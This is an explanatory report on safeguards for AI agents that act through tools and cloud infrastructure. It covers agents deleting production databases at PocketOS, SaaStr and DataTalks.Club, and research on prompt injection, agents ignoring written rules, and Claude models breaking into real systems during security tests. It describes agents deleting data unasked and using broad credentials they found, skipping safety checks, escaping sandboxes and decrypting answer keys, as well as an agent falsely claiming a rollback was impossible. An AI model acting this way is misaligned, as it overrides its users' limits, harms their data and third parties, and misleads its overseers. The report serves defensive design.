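# Safeguards for AI Agents That Act on External Tools and Infrastructure

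## How an AI agent acts on real systems and where safeguards sit

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is done. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Other software acts on the text an agent produces, so agents now run commands, change databases, send email and operate the servers that companies rent from cloud providers. A chatbot's bad answer usually does damage only if a person follows it, but an agent can do damage directly, as when one deleted the production database (the live one, on which customers depend) of a software company called PocketOS.

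A safeguard is any measure that makes harm from an agent less likely or less severe. Many safeguards, such as passwords and backups, are decades older than AI agents, but a few are new, such as a second AI model that reviews the agent's commands. What a safeguard can do depends on where it sits on the path from the model's output to the system the agent changes.

### One tool call from start to finish

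A language model only produces output. *How tool use works*, by Claude developer Anthropic, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it information and carries out its requests. Developers equip the harness with tools and write a name, a short description and the required input format for each one. A tool call is a structured request in which the model names a tool and fills in its inputs.

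OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, uses the example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders. With the details filled in, a customer's request to cancel order 123 might go like this:

1. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the developers' instructions, the list of tools and the customer's message.
2. The model writes a tool call: the tool's name, `cancel_order`, and the order number. Nothing has happened to the order yet. The call is a line of text.
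3. The harness reads that line, matches the name to a piece of ordinary code and runs the code with the number 123.
4. The code contacts the shop's order system and presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the system accepts as proof of permission.
5. The order system checks the credential and marks the order as cancelled. It may also start a refund and alert the warehouse.
6. The order system's reply goes back to the harness, which adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again. The model then writes another tool call or a closing message to the customer.

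The order system receives a well-formed request with a valid credential but not the conversation that led to it, so it handles the request the same way whether the customer wanted the cancellation, the model got the order number wrong, or an attacker wrote the message.

Coding agents follow the same loop with a much more powerful tool. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives its model a shell tool, which runs terminal commands. In Bolin's example, the model uses the tool to display a project's README, the file of introductory notes, and the harness copies the file's text into the next prompt. That call is harmless, but the same tool could delete the project. A single user message can set off hundreds of calls, so checking each one would be a lot of work for a person.

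Some tools run outside the developer's harness. Anthropic runs Claude's web searches on its own servers, and a search has usually finished before the developer's software is notified of it, so a check in the harness comes too late to stop the search.

### Four sources of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the company's coding agent, sorts dangerous actions by their cause.

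An AI agent is overeager when it understands the user's goal but takes a step the user never authorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a safety check stopped a command to release new software, and the agent ran the command again with an option that skips the check. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like competent problem-solving, and they still happen. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-page tool, though the company found minimal real-world impact.

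An honest mistake starts from a wrong belief about the facts. For example, an agent might mistake a shared resource for a test copy and delete it. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) describe a user who asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike.

Prompt injection means planting instructions in a file, web page or message to redirect an agent that reads it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives a hypothetical example in which a user asks a coding assistant to find popular projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README telling any AI to download and run a certain program. The harness copies the README into the prompt, as it would with any file, and the model may respond with a shell command that runs the attacker's program. The attack works because instructions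 and the content the agent reads reach the model in one prompt, and current models do not reliably distinguish between them. Microsoft (2025) calls this form indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the attacker is the model's user and types the instructions in.

The last source is a misaligned model, which in the textbook case pursues a goal of its own, for instance by copying data somewhere without being asked because the copy serves that goal. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice. By September it had examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued the task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, so the incidents do not meet the textbook definition. They look more like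 extreme overeagerness, though the two categories are hard to separate.

These four sources leave out users who deliberately ask for something harmful, a risk that Anthropic covers elsewhere. The source of a harmful action matters less in designing some safeguards, because a command that deletes a database has the same effect whatever led to it, and a safeguard can block the command without identifying the cause.

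### Likelihood, damage and blast radius

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. In the simplest model the two multiply:

expected loss = probability of failure × damage if it happens

The blast radius is the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. It sets an upper limit on the second factor, and therefore on the product.

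A hypothetical example shows why the ceiling on losses matters. Suppose an agent makes a destructive error once in 10,000 tasks. If it can reach only a test database that costs $500 to rebuild, the expected loss is at most five cents per task. If the same agent can reach a live database whose loss would cost $5 million, the expected loss rises to up to $500 per task, even though the model hasn't changed. To get back to five cents by improving the model alone, developers would have to cut the error rate to one in 100 million tasks, which almost nobody could measure. Even at the original rate, the chance of at least one error over 10,000 independent tasks is about 63 percent. A company that could not survive the loss of its database needs to know the maximum loss more than the average.

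According to Anthropic, better training and safeguards have steadily made agent failures less likely, but the damage a failure could theoretically cause has grown as agents gain skill and access. A year before publishing this assessment, the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now describes that level of access as routine.

An agent's blast radius is harder to work out than the definition suggests, because the agent's access includes whatever it can find. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. An estimate that counts only the credentials the agent's developers meant it to have will be too low.

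### Where a safeguard can act

The path of the cancelled order offers five places to intervene.

The first safeguards are in the model, which developers can train to avoid dangerous actions and give instructions that forbid them. These measures change how often the model produces a bad tool call, but they don't change which tools and credentials it can use.

The harness comes next. It holds the tool call while it is still text and can refuse it, pause for a person's approval or pass it to an automated reviewer. It can also run the resulting command in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. Díaz and colleagues describe a policy engine, conventional software that intercepts each request before it runs. Their sample policy blocks any purchase above $500 and asks the user to confirm one between $100 and $500. Dehghantanha justifies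 checks at this point on the grounds that, from the standpoint of classical security, the model is an untrusted source of code and its output needs validation before anything executes it.

A check in the harness covers less than it may appear to, because a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026, *guardscope*). A gateway between the harness and its tool servers can inspect those requests in full detail, but it misses a network connection that the agent's own code opens directly. Codex has a similar gap by design. Bolin notes that its sandbox applies to the shell tool Codex provides, while tools from outside servers must enforce their own protections. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that causes the side effect.

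The third place for a safeguard is the credential, which limits what a request can achieve no matter how the model came to write it. The principle of least privilege applies here, meaning that a program gets only the permissions its task requires. Permissions also need checking at each step. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read a document but has no authority to send it to anyone. If the credential never enters the agent's sandbox, nothing inside the sandbox can leak it.

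The next place for safeguards is the outside system. A database can block its own deletion while a protection setting is on, and a shop's order system can hold large cancellations for a day. Such rules apply to every request that reaches the system, including those that bypassed the harness, so they are valuable even when the earlier checks are good. But the system often belongs to another company, and the people deploying the agent are then limited to the protections that company offers.

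Recovery measures, such as backups and undo functions, work after an agent has made a change. They reduce the damage from a failure but don't prevent the failure itself. They help when a file is deleted but hardly at all when one is leaked, because they can't undo what others have learned from it.

### Guardrails and capability limits

A guardrail restricts when an agent may use a power it has. For example, a support agent may be able to cancel orders, but only after a person confirms each cancellation. A capability limit removes the power entirely, so the agent has no cancellation tool and no credential that the order system would accept for a cancellation. Developers can limit the model's own abilities, by deliberately leaving a dangerous skill out of its training, or limit its surroundings, by giving it a read-only database account. The distinction is not always clear. A rule against purchases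 above $500 looks like a guardrail, but if it has no exceptions and the agent has no other way to pay, it in effect removes the power to make large purchases.

Other writers use "guardrail" differently, which causes confusion when people compare products. Toyoda and colleagues use it only for software that screens the text going into and out of a model. In OpenAI's guide, the term also covers automatic checks on tool calls, but not human approval. Pozo Ramos's *guardrails*, a reference entry for programmers, uses the term most broadly, to include permission rules, approval prompts and sandboxes as well.

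A filter that only classifies text is not enough to guard an agent's actions. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of Llama Guard, a family of models that classify text as safe or unsafe, and the command `rm -rf /`, which tells a Unix computer to delete all its files. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the text around the command, but the command is dangerous because it cannot be undone. A model's words and its tool calls can also disagree. Cartagena (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models and found cases in all of them where the text refused a harmful request while the tool calls carried it out, so a filter that read only the text would have missed the harmful action. With safety instructions added to the prompt, 219 such cases remained.

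"Capability" also has several meanings. AI researchers usually mean a model's skill, such as its ability to write working code. People who configure agents often mean the access they have given the agent. In operating-system security, a capability is an unforgeable token that refers to a resource and carries the right to use it. Skill and access are each separate from permission. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can write a valid request to a stockbroker but operates under rules that prohibit placing an order. Unless something outside the model enforces those rules, only the model's own compliance prevents the trade.

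### Deterministic and probabilistic checks

A deterministic check always gives the same answer for the same input. Examples include the $500 purchase rule and a database that rejects writes from a read-only account. A probabilistic check gives an answer that is only likely to be right. Examples include AI models that classify text, automated reviewers and the agent's own training. According to Microsoft, a deterministic defence can guarantee that a particular attack fails, whereas a probabilistic one lowers the attack's chance of success and may miss some instances.

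Repeatability alone does not provide that guarantee. Engineers can turn off a model's randomness so that the same text always gets the same verdict, but an attacker can reword the text, and nobody can work out in advance the verdict on every new wording. By contrast, anyone can read the purchase rule's code and see how it handles a $501 purchase.

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where they are possible, but concedes that they often are not, because reliably detecting prompt injection with fixed rules remains an open research problem. Fixed rules also do not account for context. Díaz and colleagues consider an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have asked it to send a summary to a colleague, or an attacker may be stealing the contents, and a simple rule cannot distinguish the two cases because the steps are the same. If a deterministic check gets a case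 wrong, it will get it wrong every time. Such a check also covers only what its wording specifies, so a rule that blocks the command for deleting a database will not stop a command that empties every table in it.

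## What failed when agents deleted production data

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. Car rental companies use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Agents had caused similar accidents at SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, in July 2025, and at DataTalks.Club, which runs free technical courses, in February 2026. No attacker was involved in any of the three accidents. All three owners seem to have recovered their data, but two needed a cloud provider to find copies that they could not see themselves.

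### How PocketOS lost its database

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day. He describes these steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the company's systems, when it ran into a credential mismatch.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
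3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sent a single deletion request to Railway's API, the interface through which other programs control Railway's services.
5. Railway's software accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data.
6. The volume's backups disappeared with it. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest backup that PocketOS could still use was three months old.

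The deletion took nine seconds, so a person watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

Railway's version of events matches on the main points. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for the company that the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the customer's account. The request was valid, and the API handled it like any other automated request. To protect against accidental deletion, Railway waited 48 hours before erasing a volume that a customer deleted through its dashboard, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay.

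### What PocketOS got back

Reports disagree about how much data PocketOS recovered. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss" and does not mention a recovery. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Railway restored the data on Sunday evening, but with a three-month gap. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), for ABC News, reports that Crane confirmed Railway had restored the data.

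PocketOS probably recovered all of its data. Crane had just attacked Railway in public and contacted lawyers, so he had good reason to object if months of bookings were still missing. The three-month gap in later reports matches his Saturday post, written while PocketOS was running on the old backup, so those reports may have repeated it. But the evidence for a full recovery is the two companies' own statements.

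The OECD entry gives a 30-hour outage, but the "30+ hours" in Crane's post is the time between the deletion and his writing the post. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The recent data was missing for about two days. Crane and Railway both say the restoration took 30 minutes, counting from when Crane reached Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on Sunday. Crane had first tagged Cooper on X within ten minutes of the deletion.

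The accident did harm even though the data was fully recovered. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

### Competing explanations

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, and PocketOS had added its own safety rules to the project, but the agent still deleted the data. He concluded that written instructions to a model are "advisory, not enforcing" and that enforcement belongs in the systems that receive its requests. He also criticised Railway for issuing tokens with such broad permissions and for keeping backups on the volume they were meant to protect.

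Railway accepted part of this. Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make clear how much access they gave. He says that narrower tokens were available, and that the backups only looked unavailable to the customer because of how the API handled the deletion. Railway also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. After the accident, it extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to the backups. Cooper's statement to ABC News placed more responsibility on the customer, describing a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token. Abdelwahab's post also promotes Railway's own agent tools. Railway's Guardrails feature had only two live policies, which restrict how customers expose services to the internet and would not have blocked the deletion.

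ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either when it reported the recovery.

Many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, held PocketOS responsible because it had left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup with another provider. These criticisms are fair, but they do not excuse Railway, since a hurried employee with the same token could have made the same mistake. Several commenters also disputed Crane's complaint that the API never asked for confirmation, arguing that an agent would have answered yes, or made a second call if the API required one. That is a good objection to an ordinary confirmation prompt, but Crane had asked for one that an agent cannot complete, such as a message to a person's phone. A delay also avoids the problem, because the owner can still cancel after the agent has done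 everything the API requires.

A commenter quoted a later post in which Crane said that Cursor had been in plan mode, which Cursor markets as read-only until the user approves a plan. Nobody else has confirmed this. If it is true, a safeguard that PocketOS was relying on failed.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the data. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane calls this a confession, and much of the press coverage repeated it.

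The agent's answer is weak evidence of what led to the deletion. A language model answers such a question by producing text that fits the conversation so far, and an apology fits a conversation about a destroyed database. Any reasoning the model wrote before the deletion request would be more useful, but Crane's post does not include it. For this reason, The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of the details. Railway confirmed the deletion request and the token's access, but there is no similar confirmation of what the agent supposedly believed about staging.

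Parts of the answer can be compared with other evidence. It quotes a rule against destructive commands, and Crane says the wording is consistent with Cursor's documented instructions. But the rule covers git commands (git is a program that tracks versions of code), and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's API. The rule's wording therefore did not cover the deletion, although its purpose plainly did.

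### Replit and the code freeze

The agent in the SaaStr accident came from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had spent over a week building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted the production database. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

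The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's software enforced them. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported that Lemkin tried again on 20 July and wrote that the agent broke the new freeze within seconds. The more basic problem was that the app used one database for both development and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. A command that would have been a nuisance in a test database therefore destroyed real records.

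The agent's false statements after the deletion could have made the loss permanent. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database, but Lemkin found that the rollback worked. According to Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, rollbacks cover database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it. SaaStr's own account attributes the deletion to the agent having "panicked" at empty query results, an explanation that the agent itself had generated.

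Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and an investigation, NDTV reported. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a planning mode that leaves code unchanged. SaaStr expected the separation to prevent a repeat but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. That seems right, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, even if the user leaves planning mode.

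### DataTalks.Club and the swapped file

At DataTalks.Club, a person knew the agent was about to run a destructive command and let it run. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, described the accident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, writing as alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code to set up a new website on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The agent used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources. Terraform keeps a state file listing the resources it manages, and its `destroy` command deletes everything on that list.

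Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform setup that already ran his course platform, although Claude had advised keeping the two separate. Sharing the setup saved him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He later said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he had also switched off the agent's permission checks.

Grigorev had left Terraform's state file on his old laptop, so when Terraform ran on the night of 26 February, it started building a second copy of everything. He stopped it partway and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive from the old laptop, and the agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. The agent then suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. Grigorev thought this made sense and did not stop it. At about 11 pm, the command deleted the live database,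 the network and servers around it, and the automatic backups.

Fortune (2026) traced the accident to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the lost database. If the state file had still listed only the duplicates, `terraform destroy` would have removed only those. Asking Grigorev for approval would probably not have helped, since he did not know the file had changed.

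To get a fast response, he upgraded his AWS support plan, which added about 10 percent to his bill. AWS support found a backup that he could not see in his account and restored it after 24 hours. One table in the backup held 1,943,200 rows.

Grigorev made several changes to protect the data if somebody makes another mistake. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, which must be switched off before the database can be deleted. An agent with enough access could switch it off, so the setting mainly guards against accidents. He began storing backups separately from the database and outside Terraform's control. Every night an automated job now builds a new database from the latest backup and runs a query to check that it works. He also moved the state file to shared storage and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands.

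### What these reports can establish

A single well-documented accident can prove that a failure is possible. The Replit case, for example, shows that an agent may break an instruction to change nothing. But accidents alone don't give a failure rate, however many there are, because nobody has counted how often agents work with production data without causing harm. They also can't show whether agents delete databases more often than people do.

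The cases are also self-selected, because they became known when the owners chose to publish them. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Companies that can restore their data from a backup, or that fear losing customers, have little reason to announce an incident.

Most of these accounts come from people or companies with something at stake. Crane was in a dispute with his suppliers, and Railway and Replit had products to defend. Grigorev's account is easier to trust about blame because he mostly blames himself, but it is still one person's reconstruction.

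Incident databases do not remove these weaknesses. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists three press reports on PocketOS, but all three are about the accident that Crane had made public, so counting them as independent sources would overstate the evidence. The entry repeatedly qualifies its claims with "reportedly".

The table lists the safeguards missing in each case. The last column is an inference from the published accounts, because nobody has rerun the accidents with the safeguards in place.

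| Case | Absent safeguard | Where it would have acted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Token limited to managing domains | Railway's permission check | Railway refuses the deletion |
| PocketOS | 48-hour delay on API deletions | Railway's API, after it accepts the request | PocketOS cancels the deletion |
| PocketOS | Recent backup kept outside the volume | Recovery | PocketOS restores recent data itself, without waiting for Railway |
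| Replit | Separate development and production databases | The agent's database access | The agent damages only test data |
| Replit | Code freeze enforced by software | The database, before any change | The database rejects the agent's commands |
| DataTalks.Club | Separate Terraform setup for the new site | Terraform's list of resources | `destroy` removes only the new site |
| DataTalks.Club | Deletion protection | AWS, before it deletes the database | AWS refuses until someone turns protection off |
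| DataTalks.Club | Tested backup independent of the database | Recovery | Grigorev restores the data without waiting 24 hours for AWS |

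## Why the model's own judgement is not the main defence

All eight safeguards that PocketOS, SaaStr and DataTalks.Club lacked would have acted outside the model. A more careful model might also have prevented some of the damage, since nobody at PocketOS or SaaStr had asked for anything to be deleted. Models are becoming more careful, so it is reasonable to ask why designers don't rely on their judgement. A model's judgement here means its tendency, which comes from its training and instructions, to choose safe actions when nothing forces it to.

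### Small failure rates over many actions

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake with probability p each time it acts. Suppose also that the actions are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in the next. The chance of getting through n actions without a mistake is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

For 10,000 actions, the formula gives these results:

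| Failure rate per action | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1% |

Ten thousand actions is not many. If each message from a user sets off 100 tool calls, a team gets there with 100 messages.

Very low failure rates are also very hard to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that an agent fails less than once in a million actions, testers would need about three million actions in a row without a failure, and those actions would have to resemble the agent's real work.

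Most actions can't do serious damage, which lowers the overall risk. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. If only the other 720 could cause serious harm, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would give a 51 percent chance of at least one failure among them, compared with near certainty if all 10,000 could. But that improvement comes from the sandbox, since the model's failure rate is the same in both cases.

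The independence assumption is wrong in practice, because an agent that has misread its task tends to keep misreading it. Suppose the 10,000 actions fall into 200 sessions of 50, and in one session out of 1,000 the agent gets everything wrong. The average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of bad actions is still ten. Because the failures are clustered, the chance of any failure drops to about 18 percent, but each failed session contains 50 bad actions.

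The failure rate also depends on the situation, so a rate measured in ordinary use does not predict how often the agent will fail when an attacker chooses the situation, or when a fault in its environment puts every copy in the same unusual position.

### Written rules that nothing enforces

Telling the agent what it must not do is an obvious way to lower the failure rate. Lemkin did this with his code freeze, and Crane with his project rules. Their accidents show that such rules can fail, but finding out how often takes an experiment.

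*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested simulated agents with a collection of 507 tools for jobs such as payments, messaging and analytics. Each agent was authorised to work in one area. Uppala wrote 200 tasks that pushed the agents towards tools from other areas. In one task, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer ordered an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000.

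Three models attempted every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw all the tools and had no guidance. In the second, its instructions listed the tools it could use and forbade the rest. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and its tools) removed the forbidden tools from the tool list before the model saw it. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

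| Model | No guidance | Written rule | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, so they would hold for any model. The proxy also checks each call as it arrives, in case the model names a tool that was not on its list. This guarantee depends on the proxy's policy and the tokens that identify each agent. An agent with a stolen token or too broad a role would get past the proxy.

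The middle column needs more caution. Uppala forced the models to pick a tool every time, so they could not refuse. Uppala also gave them 100 requests that their authorised tools could not satisfy, and this time let them decline. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the written rule and called no tool in 99 percent of these cases, so its 11.5 percent is probably too high for normal use. Qwen called no tool in 35 percent of cases and Llama in 13 percent, though the tools they did call were not necessarily forbidden. All three models are small by current standards, and Uppala tried only one wording of the rule. The paper also concludes that obedience has no reliable relationship to a model's general ability, but three models are too few to establish that.

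Even so, the written rule helped every model, and it helped Llama a great deal. But the benefit ranged from slight to large, and someone deploying an agent could not have predicted from the rule alone how much it would help.

An agent can also take unnecessary risks without breaking any rule. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool than the job requires. Each of its 544 scenarios offered three tools with narrow access and three with broad access, any of which could do the job. The narrow tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection. An agent failed if it used a broad tool within five turns while it still had a narrow one it hadn't tried.

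Of the eleven models, six failed in more than 30 percent of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B at 64.9 percent, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet stayed below 10 percent. Errors made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 went straight to a broad tool in only 5 scenarios, but used one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent similarly looked for another token after it hit a credential problem.

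This test is strict, because the agents were allowed to use all six tools and many people would also try something else after two connection errors. But using a broad tool increases the potential damage, whether or not the choice to use it was understandable.

Yang and colleagues also found that training a model to refuse harmful requests did not teach it to prefer narrow tools. One such training method cut the harmfulness score of a Qwen2.5 model from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's unnecessary use of broad tools rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Written instructions to prefer narrow tools helped, though less once those tools began to fail. Training aimed at this specific habit worked better. It greatly reduced Qwen3-8B's unnecessary use of broad tools, but the model still used them unnecessarily in 27 percent of scenarios.

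### Good judgement with the wrong facts

A model can only judge the information it receives. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. The prompt looked like routine instructions from a co-worker, but one step was to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times.

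Anthropic explains that its model-level defences depend on what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. It adds that a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. That is debatable, since a careful contractor might ask why credentials need to be sent outside the company, and a better model might also flag the request. But the model could not detect that the employee had been deceived, while a block on outgoing traffic would have worked without that information. The 25 runs all used one prompt, so they show how consistently this attack worked on Claude but can't give a success rate for phishing in general.

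The four cybersecurity-test incidents at Anthropic show in much more detail how judgement fails. In each, a Claude model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which involved retrieving a secret from a machine in a fictional scenario. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had left it open through a configuration mistake. No prompt listed the systems in scope. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products.

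In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One of these companies leaked credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system after its assigned target shut down. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

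Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test whether it could have recognised that the systems were real, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies answered yes for 79 percent of the results. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 percent of its actions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because nobody asked the model this question during the incident. But it described the results as part of the simulation in 72 percent of its actions, so it had not simply overlooked the question.

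Better evidence that its target was real did not always change what the model did. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share in which it carried on stayed at about 45 percent. An explicit statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by the original route, although in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

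Reminders quickly lost much of their effect. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, the model stopped in only 40 percent. An instruction at the start of a long session may therefore have little effect by the time it matters.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in four runs. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its judgement was usable, but it didn't know that the attack was unauthorised and almost never checked.

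The internal research model eventually recognised a real company's name and stopped, but this seems to have been luck. When Anthropic replayed that moment for up to ten more actions, the model stopped only 5.5 percent of the time. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, it would have stopped within 20 stretches about 68 percent of the time. If the decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth. The same model abandoned the task in every replay where, soon after the target went down, it was offered a permitted way to report that the exercise was broken.

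The exercises were partly to blame. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the false statement about internet access may have led the models to doubt that the systems they saw were real. But agents in ordinary use also work from false information. At SaaStr, the development database was also the live one, and at DataTalks.Club, the list of resources to delete was out of date. A safeguard that works only when the agent has accurate information will fail in these cases.

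Anthropic changed its interpretation during the investigation. In July, it called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. The PocketOS agent's "confession" is also weak evidence, because it is a model's own statement.

### Fewer mistakes, more unexpected routes

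Anthropic expects more capable models to misread situations less often but to find more ways around restrictions "nobody thought to write down". Its examples include Claude escaping a sandbox to finish a task and searching a project's history for the answers to a coding test. In another case, Claude worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

The first half of this claim fits the results of Yang and colleagues, where two small models did worst. The second half rests mainly on examples, and we have to separate a model's ability from its willingness. In simulations based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. The older Opus 4.6 did so in 21 percent, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 percent. In a second set of simulations, about ordinary coding and data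 work, attempts to escape the sandbox fell from 56 percent with Opus 4.6 to 15 percent with Opus 5 and zero with Mythos 5.1.

So willingness to take harmful actions does not rise steadily with capability, and it can fall sharply from one model to the next. These rates are rough. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The damage a model can do when its judgement fails does grow with capability, because a weak model that tries to get past a restriction will often not succeed.

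A model's judgement may also become harder to check. Developers now learn a lot about a model's decisions by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Lindsey's team at Anthropic is working on methods that inspect the model's internal activity directly.

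### The case for relying more on judgement

Models have become hard to fool. Anthropic reports that on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and adapted to earlier failures. At a rate of exactly 0.1 percent, 100 independent attempts would have produced about 9.5 percent. Rounding could explain the difference, since a true rate of 0.06 percent would give about 6 percent. Either way, the defence did not collapse under repeated attempts. This success rate may be good enough for a low-value target, but it is much less reassuring for a company that receives attacks all day.

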